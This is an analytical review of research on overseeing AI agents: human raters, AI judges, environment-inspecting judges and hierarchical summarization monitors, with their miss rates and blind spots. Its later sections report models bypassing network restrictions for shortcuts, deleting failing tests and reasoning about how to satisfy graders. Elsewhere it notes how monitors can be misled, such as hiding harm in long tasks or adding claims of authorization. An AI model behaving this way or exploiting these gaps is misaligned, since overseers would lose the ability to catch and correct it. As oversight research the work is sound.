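Saving some time at the same accuracy benefits one person checking one answer, but it can lead to more errors in total when a company collects verdicts in bulk. Suppose a company asks for 10,000 verdicts on web-agent runs, 2,000 of which are bad, and its raters make errors at the same rates as those in the controlled study. They would pass about 917 bad runs with either interface, but the new one would cut reviewing time from about 647 hours to 615. If the company used the saved hours to collect more verdicts, it would also collect more false acceptances.

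Having three people judge each run and taking the majority verdict would hardly help. If each rater independently accepts a bad run 46% of the time, at least two out of three will accept it 44% of the time. Raters who all see the same misleading check mark are not independent, so the real gain would probably be even smaller. For a run that most people would wrongly accept, a majority vote makes a false acceptance more likely.

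Rechecking the acceptances that raters felt unsure about would be a better idea. This might work with the ordinary record, where confidence averaged 5.05 for correct acceptances and 3.64 for false ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random correct acceptance would have higher confidence than a random false one about 76% of the time. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, and the same calculation gives 48%, slightly worse than chance. The company would have just as many false acceptances as before and would lose a useful way of finding them. If the verdicts were used for training, the accepted bad runs would count as successes, and giving more weight to confident verdicts wouldn't filter them out.

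These percentages are uncertain because the samples are small. Other factors could also make the true miss rate much higher or lower than 46%.

All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had used agents before, so less experienced users might miss more. The participants were probably also more careful than usual because they knew the researchers were testing their judgment. Many redid the task in the browser, and several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life. Redoing the task may also have hidden a difference between the two interfaces, since people who work out the answer themselves have little need of either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* makes the broader criticism that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial verification tasks.

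The share of wrong answers also matters. Half of the answers in the controlled study and two thirds in the design study were wrong, so raters had good reason to be suspicious. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. If only one run in fifty is bad, a rater may see dozens of good ones before a bad one. On the other hand, the studies used questions that couldn't be settled from one screenshot, and people may do better on simpler ones.

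### Later studies of web and coding agents

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make checking less passive. They first labeled 96 web-agent runs by hand. The average run had 12 steps and visited five pages, but verifying the answer required only about a quarter of the steps and two fifths of the pages. The rest was mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation.

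The HANSEL system uses a language model to select the pages that matter. It then reopens each page live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searches in Highland Park instead. The reopened page shows the wrong location in the search box, where the user can correct it and see the right results.

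Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks, and for the other half they had the agent's answer with links to its sources. The step-by-step record was available in both cases. Participants had to submit the correct answer, which is harder than giving a pass-or-fail verdict. They succeeded in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the links. Successful trials took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links, and participants reported much less effort with HANSEL.

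As with the combined Magentic-UI interface, the gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Four extra successes out of 56 could easily be chance. Unlike the green check marks, which repeated the agent's claims, the live pages people saw here were evidence the agent hadn't written. This should protect against false statements, but a study of 14 people is too small to confirm it. The model can still omit important pages, and it missed 14% of those identified by the hand labels.

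In *Looks Fine to Me*, the largest of these experiments, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for short Python tasks. Participants could read all the code, so this isn't strictly a test of summaries. But they also saw whether the code had passed a set of automatic checks, which is a very short summary of the run. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

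In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some further checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so very few of the failures came from simply trusting the checks. In 23 of those 65 cases, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant.

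In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to consider how the code might go wrong. Someone who has spent several minutes running other tests may feel that they have checked thoroughly, as the web-agent raters did after checking the arithmetic.

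Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, and people who have found a problem have a reason to keep working, so the experiment doesn't show whether making participants slow down would have helped them catch more defects.

Raters' assessments of their own thoroughness may be an alternative to confidence for deciding which verdicts to recheck. Confidence was almost the same whether or not participants had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A review team could therefore collect these ratings and recheck verdicts where a rater's score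 was low compared with their other scores. Comparing scores between raters would be less useful, because people who generally rated themselves highly hadn't necessarily checked more. Some of the difference may be hindsight, since finding a defect gives people a reason to feel thorough.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that alertness fades quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a review team could mix known bad runs into the queue, which would measure how many its raters miss and might keep them alert. The team would have to do this often, because a single good run may undo the effect.

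## AI judges shown different views of the same run

Once a person has judged a run, they can't judge it again as if for the first time, so studies of people have to compare different raters or different runs. An AI judge keeps nothing from one call to the next, so researchers can give the same model the final reply from a run, then every step, then the files the agent changed, and see whether its verdict differs. The comparison is less reliable if anything else varies, such as the judge's instructions or tools.

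### The reply alone, or every step

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, made such a comparison on a simulated refund desk. For each request, the agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy and check eligibility. It should then refund exactly the authorized amount, or escalate the case if the customer isn't eligible, and reply. A fixed script that always follows this procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi also made faulty runs by changing one thing in a run by the same script and replaying it, so that the simulated shop supplied every tool result. This produced 50 runs with each of six faults, and nobody had to label them.

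Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge saw the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The step judge also saw every thought, tool call and result, and had instructions to check each step.

| Fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge flagged | Step judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
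| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean run) | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged about three quarters of the improper refunds, but it can't have detected that they were improper. For the first four faults, the faulty and clean versions of a run have identical replies, so the judge received the same text for both. The same problem affected the summary that omitted the deleted test. The judge flagged so many improper refunds because it often flagged replies that granted any refund. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, compared with 10 of the other 66.

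Mohammadi therefore takes the rate at which a judge flags the faulty runs and subtracts the rate at which it flags the clean versions of the same runs. On this measure, the reply-only judge scores 0 percentage points on the first four faults, 66 on early stops and 16 on invented promises. The step judge scores 100 on the first four faults, 96 on early stops and 18 on invented promises.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the reply-only judge would flag about 31 of them along with 314 clean runs, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. The step judge raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 100 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, just over half of its flags would be right.

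The step judge had different instructions as well as more to read, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. Telling the reply-only judge to check each step didn't help, since it had no steps to check. A judge that saw every step but was asked only about the reply flagged all 100 improper refunds, 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. It flagged none of their clean versions. The judge needed to see the steps to catch any of the four hidden faults, but the instruction to check them helped only with the two that involved no money.

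These later tests ran on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and the reply-only judge's results changed even though its model and prompt stayed the same. Its false-alarm rate fell from 33% to 23%, and its detection rates on the hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%. A team that tracked only detection rates would have seen a drop of up to 54 points, even though the judge was not actually detecting the faults in either set of tests.

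Invented promises are a different kind of failure, because the step judge had all the information it needed to catch them. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had also canceled a subscription, which appears nowhere in the record. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged one, about a voucher, all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of those 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it. A majority vote of three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time.

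Real agents make some of the six kinds of mistake more often than others. When Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests, a rule-based checker found 13 bad runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped early. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of these and 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker. The judge that saw the steps flagged 6 of the bad runs and 4 of those that passed. In the seven bad runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved. For this fault, seeing the steps reduced flags on both the bad runs and the runs that passed. The numbers are small, and some flags on the 47 runs may be right, because the checker can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises.

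All of these rates come from one refund desk and small models that were old by 2026. The zero rate on the hidden faults would still hold for any judge that sees only the request and the reply.

### Long runs and nearly matching instructions

The refund experiment shows little about finding one bad step among hundreds, because each clean run had only six steps. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used desktop tasks with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. People recorded the runs in applications such as design tools and office software. Annotators wrote two instructions that differed in one important requirement, then carried out both. Each recording counts as a good run when paired with its own instruction and as a bad run when paired with the other. After review, the collection had 523 good and 850 bad runs.

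In one bad run, the task requires a triangle in a logo. The person draws a pentagon, then recolors and exports it exactly as instructed. Bad runs in this collection are competent work that doesn't meet the request, so they may contain no errors or abandoned attempts that would alert a judge.

As a control, Lù and colleagues gave a judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, all the screenshots and actions but not the instruction. It called 98.9% of the runs successful. (The published counts, 246 of 251 good runs and all 273 bad ones, come to 99.0%.) Good and bad runs evidently look equally finished, so a judge can tell them apart only by comparing what happened with what the user wanted. This is also why the web-agent raters went wrong when they accepted an answer because the process seemed reasonable. The control doesn't show that the model is this lenient when it knows the task, because "successful" has no clear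 meaning without an instruction.

Two other controls restored the instruction but removed some of the evidence. The judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good runs it accepts and the share of bad runs it rejects, was 49.1% with only the final screenshot and 57.7% with the full list of actions but no screenshots. Guessing scores 50%. The final screen may show a finished logo or a sent message without showing which file went into it, and most of these tasks also involve two applications.

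Lù and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with the entire run or with tools for choosing what to inspect. The whole-run judges received every action and a scaled-down screenshot from every step in a single request. The tool-using judges started with the run saved as files, then searched the action list and chose which screenshots to open. The table covers six of the eight models tested both ways. Its accuracy figures are for the 528 hardest items, while its screenshot averages are for the whole collection.

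| Model | Whole run: balanced accuracy | Good accepted / bad rejected | With tools: balanced accuracy | Good accepted / bad rejected | Average screenshots opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 56.4% / 80.7% | 80.9% | 71.8% / 90.0% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 70.0% / 84.7% | 77.7% | 65.6% / 89.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 85.9% / 47.2% | 69.2% | 67.4% / 71.1% | 8.4 |
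| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 93.8% / 61.5% | 70.4% | 75.3% / 65.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 95.2% / 43.9% | 64.6% | 77.1% / 52.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 63.0% / 57.1% | 46.8% | 61.7% / 31.9% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points with tools, and Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7. For the hard items, Lù and colleagues picked runs that three other models had often misjudged while using tools, which could have put tools at a disadvantage. But on the 683 easier items, GPT-5.5 also did better with tools (92.6%) than without (84.4%), and Qwen 3.6 27B again did worse with tools (93.6%) than without (96.0%).

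A judge that chooses which evidence to view can miss the deciding fact, just as a summary can omit it. Gemma 4 31B opened about one screenshot per run, the minimum its prompt asked for, and did slightly worse than guessing on the hard items. Opening more screenshots did not always help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and improved very little.

Tools also made four of the six models stricter judges. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B rejected slightly more of the bad runs but wrongly rejected 25% of the good ones, up from 6%. Someone using it to pick successful runs for training would discard about four times as many good runs.

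The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The tool-using judges ran inside coding-agent software that also managed their context and determined how they read files, and the choice of software can change scores a lot. With the same prompt, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6%, 70.4% and 51.2% in three such programs, a wider spread than any gap between the whole-run and tool-using judges in the table. Image resolution also differed, and small text may have been unreadable in the shrunken screenshots.

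The judges had the most trouble with unrequested side effects. In one run, the person completed a project-management workflow as asked but posted the update to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the full collection, the best tool-using judge both rejected these runs and correctly named the problem only 24% of the time. The other 76% includes runs it rejected but mislabeled, so it wrongly accepted fewer than 76%.

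Lù and colleagues warn that their collection covers near misses but not the crashes, loops and gradual drift that agents also produce. They didn't measure agreement between independent annotators, and their judges saw only screenshots and actions, not the applications' underlying state. Because the study used human recordings, the judges also never had to deal with the confident final report that an agent writes about its own work.

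### Evidence outside the record

Even a judge that reads every step of a trajectory can use only the information recorded there. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) give an invented example in which a user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group. The agent does so, and the trajectory looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company. The trajectory does not show that address, so a faithful summary would not mention it either.

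Three judges were given different views of each run. The record judge read the task, the agent's actions and messages, and, in some tests, its stated reasoning. The environment judge saw none of this but could inspect the computer or website afterwards with read-only tools. The combined judge had both the record and the tools. The table shows how many harmful runs each judge caught, and how many a team would catch by flagging every run that either the record judge or the environment judge flagged.

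| Test set | Harmful runs | Record judge | Environment judge | Combined judge | Record or environment judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 | 39 | 40 (of 43 with a verdict) | 41 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 47 |

The record judge may have done so badly on browser tasks because a mouse click, unlike most typed commands, doesn't show what it will change. In one task, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's own. The record showed that it had saved a card, but not that it had replaced one.

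The environment judge also missed some harms. The record judge alone caught ten, and in eight of those the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. In another case, the agent deleted documents. The environment judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, and the record judge missed the harm too. Only the combined judge, which could see the deletion command and look at the folder, caught it.

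How the two views compare depends heavily on what counts as harm. For the file-system and browser tasks, Setia and colleagues counted a run as harmful if an independent check found damage in the environment, which favors the environment judge. In OS-Harm, an existing set of computer-use runs, people labeled the runs from their trajectories, which favors the record judge. Of the 86 OS-Harm runs that people labeled harmless, the environment judge flagged 14 as harmful and the record judge flagged 6, but some of the 14 could be real harms that the people could not see. The record judge answered in one call, while the environment judge averaged 24 tool calls on OS-Harm, so some of its advantage elsewhere may come from the extra work.

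Setia and colleagues argue against giving one judge both views, because the combined judge investigated less. Under the same budget, it made 12.6 tool calls per OS-Harm run, about half as many as the environment judge. They conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops investigating on its own. Similarly, many people checking the web agent opened the record only when the agent's answer looked unlikely.

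The combined judge clearly put in less effort, but this may not have made it less accurate, because a judge that can read about a command in the record has less need to look for its effects. Setia and colleagues state in their abstract that the combined judge missed more harms than the environment judge, but by their counts it missed fewer (24 of 126, compared with 28 of 127). The counts do support keeping two separate judges and flagging a run if either one does. That rule caught 109 harms, compared with the combined judge's 102, but it raised 15 false alarms on OS-Harm instead of 14 and cost about 1.7 times as much.

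In a smaller experiment on two file-system tasks, Setia and colleagues kept the agent's command and its result identical and varied only the surrounding text. Requiring the agent to write a longer report had little effect on the record judge's verdicts. When the task opened with a long statement that the work was authorized, the record judge caught the harm in one of six runs, down from four. The environment judge, which never saw the text, caught it in all six runs in both conditions. With so few runs, the drop could be chance (p = 0.24). A claim of authorization also changes more than the tone, because in some settings it would make an action acceptable. If the effect is real, the judge's mistake was to treat an unverified claim as enough to make the action acceptable.

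### Fixed sections for very long transcripts

Some transcripts exceed four million characters, so even a judge with full access has to decide where to look. Fei and colleagues write that a single open-ended request to critique a trajectory "reliably collapses onto whatever is most salient in the last few thousand tokens." If so, a judge given the whole run could still evaluate only its ending.

They offer this as a reason for their judge's design but report no experiment that tests it, so it is best read as their experience from building such a system. The direction of the bias is also not obvious, since the summarizers that Alessa and colleagues measured sometimes favored the beginning of a text.

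Fei and colleagues force the judge to cover the whole run by making it write a separate section for each of six research stages, from planning to self-review, and one for problems that cross stages. Each section must list a minimum number of issues, from two for cross-stage problems to ten for execution. At least 85% of the issues must include something a reader can check, such as a line number, a file name or an exact value. A program counts all this and rejects documents that fall short. It also looks for some of the quoted passages in the source files, which makes invented quotations more likely to be caught. After a rejection, a fresh session has to produce at least five more issues than the previous session did.

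A judge with a quota of 28 issues may report 28 issues even in a good run. The instructions require a section on what the agent did well, and they allow fewer issues when one fatal error ended the run early, but not when little went wrong. A line number shows that the judge looked at a line, but the judge may still have misunderstood it.

On 50 trajectories labeled by three experts, the structured judge still did better than a single open-ended call. It found 81% of the failures the experts had labeled, against 64% for the single call, and 85% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels, against 70%. But the structured judge could open the agent's code and data and run programs, while the single call had only the transcript. The extra evidence might account for the whole improvement, so the result neither confirms the claim about endings nor shows that fixed sections help.

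A proper test could use Mohammadi's method of inserting faults. An experimenter could put the same fault near the start, middle or end of a long run, and give each version to the same judge with and without the fixed sections. If Fei and colleagues are right, the open-ended judge would miss mainly the early faults, and the judge with fixed sections would catch early faults as often as later ones. Runs without inserted faults would show whether the quotas produce false alarms.

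### Deciding how much to show

A short selection from the log can be enough when somebody knows in advance what to look for. In the example of the deleted refund test, a program could extract the two test counts from every run with very little compute, and the rest of the log would not affect the result. This check would miss an agent that weakens a test without deleting it, because both counts would be 62. A judge that reads every step has some chance of noticing a trick that nobody had listed.

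A judge can work out many of the things to look for from the user's instruction. If the user asked for a logo with a triangle, the judge can go to the screenshots where the triangle appears and ignore the rest. Unrequested actions are harder to find this way, because no instruction lists everything the agent should leave alone. To find them, a judge probably needs the complete list of actions. It can then open the few screenshots that show where a message went or what a deletion removed.

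A team that lets the judge do the selecting should test it in the software it will use, on pairs of good and bad runs that differ in one detail. GPT-5.5's gain from tools is weak evidence of how another model will use them. The team should also check the final reply separately, because the step judge at the refund desk verified the procedure but let most of the invented promises through.

Adding a judge that inspects the environment increases the number of reviews as well as computing time. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and the judges perform as they did on OS-Harm. The record judge would catch about 134 harmful runs and raise about 680 false alarms. Flagging every run that either judge flags would catch about 154 and raise about 1,710 false alarms. That is around 50 extra reviews for each additional harm caught, which may be worthwhile for stolen credentials but probably isn't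 for a miscalculated restocking fee. The gain was far larger on the browser tasks, where the number of harms caught rose from 5 to 21 out of 22. The environment judge raised no false alarms there, but it gave no verdict on about half of the harmless runs, so someone would have to decide what to do with those.

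## Monitoring agents by summarizing summaries

All of these judges look at one run at a time, but some misuse isn't visible in a single run. Suppose a user asks an agent to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The run can look the same in both cases, even to a judge that reads every step and inspects the website afterwards.

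Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the company's solution, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries.

### From one click to a click farm

The model first reads a single prompt and Claude's response to it, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It then writes a summary of a few hundred tokens with a fixed structure, covering what the user wanted, any effects on the outside world, and details such as the language of the conversation. Sumers and colleagues keep the summarizer's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

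Next, the model receives hundreds of these interaction summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and writes a usage summary that categorizes the user's activity, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. If a user had 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the raw text would total 30 million tokens, far too much for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total only 90,000. From these, the model can detect patterns across interactions, such as an account that does almost nothing except click on advertisements.

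Anthropic also uses the more traditional method, a classifier that scores each interaction separately. This method can miss a click farm, because each click may look harmless on its own. A classifier also mainly detects the kinds of harm that its developers trained it to recognize. The summarizing model's instructions define tiers of harm with examples of each, but also tell it to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions don't cover. For example, it has flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions didn't explicitly mention.

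The model assigns a harm tier, which determines what goes to a person for review. The reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to indicate a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample from the same account. The random sample is useful because the model chose the citations and may have picked ones that fit its conclusion. If three cited interactions all involve advertisements but 20 random ones are ordinary shopping, the usage summary is exaggerated. Anthropic warns or bans users whose violations it confirms.

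Grouping interactions by user could miss someone who spread 300 clicks over 50 accounts, because six clicks per account might not stand out. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users and might detect this kind of coordination, but it doesn't analyze individual users in the same depth.

### What the 96% and 98% measure

To validate the first stage, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original prompts and responses. Some of the interactions came from real use and others from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the model. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (including everything important).

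Raters could answer "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". "Mostly" allowed minor deficiencies, "Partially" meant major ones, and "No" meant that the summary was misleading or lacked critical information. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 96% were accurate enough to judge harm, meaning a rating of "Mostly" or better, and 98% were complete enough. Sumers and colleagues don't give the number of summaries, so the margin of error is unknown.

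These percentages describe the average interaction, but a monitor is usually looking for rare ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 interactions, 10 are harmful and 98% of the summaries are complete enough, which leaves 200 that are not. If 5 of the harmful interactions are among those 200 and their summaries leave out the harmful part, a monitor that reads only the summaries could miss half of the harmful interactions.

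| Hypothetical interactions | Complete summary | Incomplete summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,795 | 195 | 9,990 |
| All | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Completeness is 98% overall but 50% among the harmful interactions, so anyone who works only from the summaries can catch at most half of the harmful interactions.

If incomplete summaries occurred at random, there would be only about an 18% chance that even one of the ten harmful interactions had one. But they may be more common in harmful interactions, because a user could hide a harmful request in a long, dull task or add text that misleads the summarizer. They may also be less common there, because the summarizer is instructed to look for harm. The overall completeness figure is compatible with either possibility. Anthropic could have distinguished them by reporting completeness separately for harmful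 interactions, and the red-teaming sample would have been a good place to start.

Inaccurate summaries can also cause false alarms. At 96% accuracy, about 400 of the 10,000 summaries would have more than minor inaccuracies. If one in ten of those reported a harm that hadn't happened, reviewers would have to sort through 40 false alarms to find the five real cases.

The two percentages are much more reassuring for patterns of behavior than for single acts. If the summarizer lost the important detail in 2% of a click farm's 300 interactions, 294 would still show it. But a serious act that occurs in only one interaction would be missed if that interaction's summary left it out. It could also be lost in the second stage, where that short summary is condensed along with hundreds of others. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable percentages for usage summaries, which are harder to score because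 they contain more inference, but they report that these summaries were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" in practice.

### Why people need to open unflagged records

Reviewers checked the original interactions only for accounts whose usage summaries looked suspicious. Sumers and colleagues used the reviewers' judgments to measure precision (the share of flagged cases that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the system flags).

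Recall is harder to measure because a reviewer who reads a usage summary can notice that a violation it describes has the wrong harm tier, but can't notice a violation that the summary leaves out. In the hypothetical example, reviewers could confirm the five visible harms, never learn about the other five, and calculate a recall of 100% when the true figure is 50%.

To detect problems that the summaries omit, someone has to read complete records that the system did not flag. These records should be chosen at random, because choosing them by their summaries would repeat the summarizer's omissions. Anthropic's random sample doesn't serve this purpose, because it comes only from accounts already under suspicion.

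Random checks need large samples when harm is rare. If 5 of 9,995 unflagged interactions are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of including at least one, and raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 4,500. Finding no harm in 300 records would still be consistent with roughly 100 missed harms, so such a check can rule out a very high miss rate but can't show that the rate is low. Planting known bad cases could measure both how many errors human raters miss and how many summaries include the harm. This needs far fewer records, but it tests only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

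Sumers and colleagues object that having people review unflagged traffic could violate users' privacy and is impractical at the scale of modern AI use. Reviewing a sample of a few hundred would be practical, so privacy seems the stronger objection.

### Summaries of an agent learning Diplomacy

Privacy is less of an obstacle when the records come from training, because the developer usually sets the tasks. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted Anthropic's method to study how an agent, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, changed while learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other.

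Each trajectory was about 50,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed each one to about 10,000 tokens, phase by phase, and then combined 36 of these summaries from the same training batch into another 10,000-token summary. Each batch summary covered about 1.8 million tokens of play. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 of them and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent's behavior changed during training. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly proposed peace immediately before attacking.

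For comparison, Yan and colleagues also generated hypotheses with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, which often respond to recognizable kinds of text. They ran the raw trajectories through a second model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less active in later batches. They then grouped similar features into broader hypotheses.

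Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated hypotheses from all of these sources without knowing the source of each. In a separate test, AI judges saw two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and had to decide which was earlier, both with and without a hypothesis to guide them. A hypothesis passed if it improved their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

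| Source of hypotheses | Developers found helpful | Developers found clear | Passed test with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

Hypotheses from summaries were rated highest but did worst when tested. Even the figure of 3 out of 14 is hard to verify, because the paper prints p-values for only six of the summary-based hypotheses, all between 0.41 and 0.75.

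In a second user study, 32 people did a similar task. Without a hypothesis, their accuracy was about 48%, no better than guessing. One of the six summary-based hypotheses, that the agent increasingly targeted Germany, raised accuracy to 89%. With the other five, accuracy was between 0% and 33%. The simple average of accuracy was 32% across the six summary-based hypotheses and 57% across the 12 feature-based ones.

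These results are noisy. People gave 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, so there were only about eight responses with each hypothesis and eight without it. Yan and colleagues appear to have measured every gain against the same overall baseline of 48%, so some of the differences between gains may come from some excerpts being harder than others.

Accuracy so far below 50% is also odd, since a useless hypothesis should leave people guessing. The two lowest scores among the summary-based hypotheses, 20% and 0%, were for behavior that supposedly became rarer. Someone who sees such behavior in one excerpt should choose the other as the later one, which would be easy to get backwards.

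The test may also have been unfair to the summaries. A claim such as "the agent avoids early elimination more often" is about whole games, but a 250-token excerpt covers only about half a percent of a trajectory. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that short excerpts put these broader hypotheses at a disadvantage. The results show that the developers' approval was poor evidence of whether people could use the hypotheses, but not that the hypotheses were false. Some could be tested directly from the game logs. For example, a program could check the claim about early elimination by counting the eliminations in each batch.

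The summaries also missed some changes in style. As training went on, the agent increasingly posed as an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. The features picked this up, but Yan and colleagues describe it as largely invisible to the summarizer. The first-stage instructions asked for the exact text of every message the agent sent, so the roleplay probably survived the first stage and disappeared in the second. If so, checking only the first-stage summaries would not have revealed the loss.

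### Anthropic's reviews of training transcripts

Anthropic now uses recursive summarization to study its models during training and describes the results in system cards, which it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and scored every summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read these summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

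The review's most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The tool flagged a broader range of attempts to gain blocked access in about 0.2% of episodes. The model also sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem, like the agent in the refund example.

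This is good evidence that the method can find rare behavior. Someone who read 100 random transcripts in full would have about a 1% chance of seeing a successful network bypass. But the reported rates depend on what the review detected. If the summaries left out half of the bypasses, the true rate would be about twice the reported one.

Reviewing training is easier than monitoring users in one respect: Anthropic needs to find every harmful account to stop misuse, but only a few examples to learn that a model has a bad habit. Suppose a behavior occurs in one of every 100,000 episodes, and each summary independently has a 50% chance of revealing it. A review of 300,000 episodes would miss the behavior about 22% of the time, and a review of a million would miss it less than 1% of the time. Reviewing more episodes can compensate for random omissions, but it doesn't help if the summarizer always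 leaves out a certain kind of behavior.

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic repeated the review with Opus 4.7 as the summarizing model. The main finding was that mentions of graders and hidden tests had increased. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic bases its claim of an increase on an anecdotal comparison with earlier models, and the newer summarizer may be better at detecting such mentions. Running the same summarizer on transcripts from Opus 4.8 and an earlier model would help show whether the increase is real.

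Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that similar reasoning sometimes occurs without appearing in the transcript. In those cases, even a perfect summary would not reveal it.

The most recent and largest of these reviews appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports that the company inspected more than a million training transcripts with recursive summarization. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally. Experts read hundreds of transcripts during the whole alignment assessment, some of them from outside training, so people can have read only a tiny fraction of the million in full.

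### When the summarizer and the agent are alike

For both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, one Claude model summarized the work of another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. For example, if both models treated a shortcut as normal, the summarizer might leave it out. The reviews did report deleted tests and network bypasses, so the models evidently catch at least some of these, but they may still have blind spots that nobody has found.

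Anthropic could have models from other companies summarize a sample of the same transcripts. The Opus 4.8 system card already includes a separate audit, run by the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models from three companies judged simulated scenarios.

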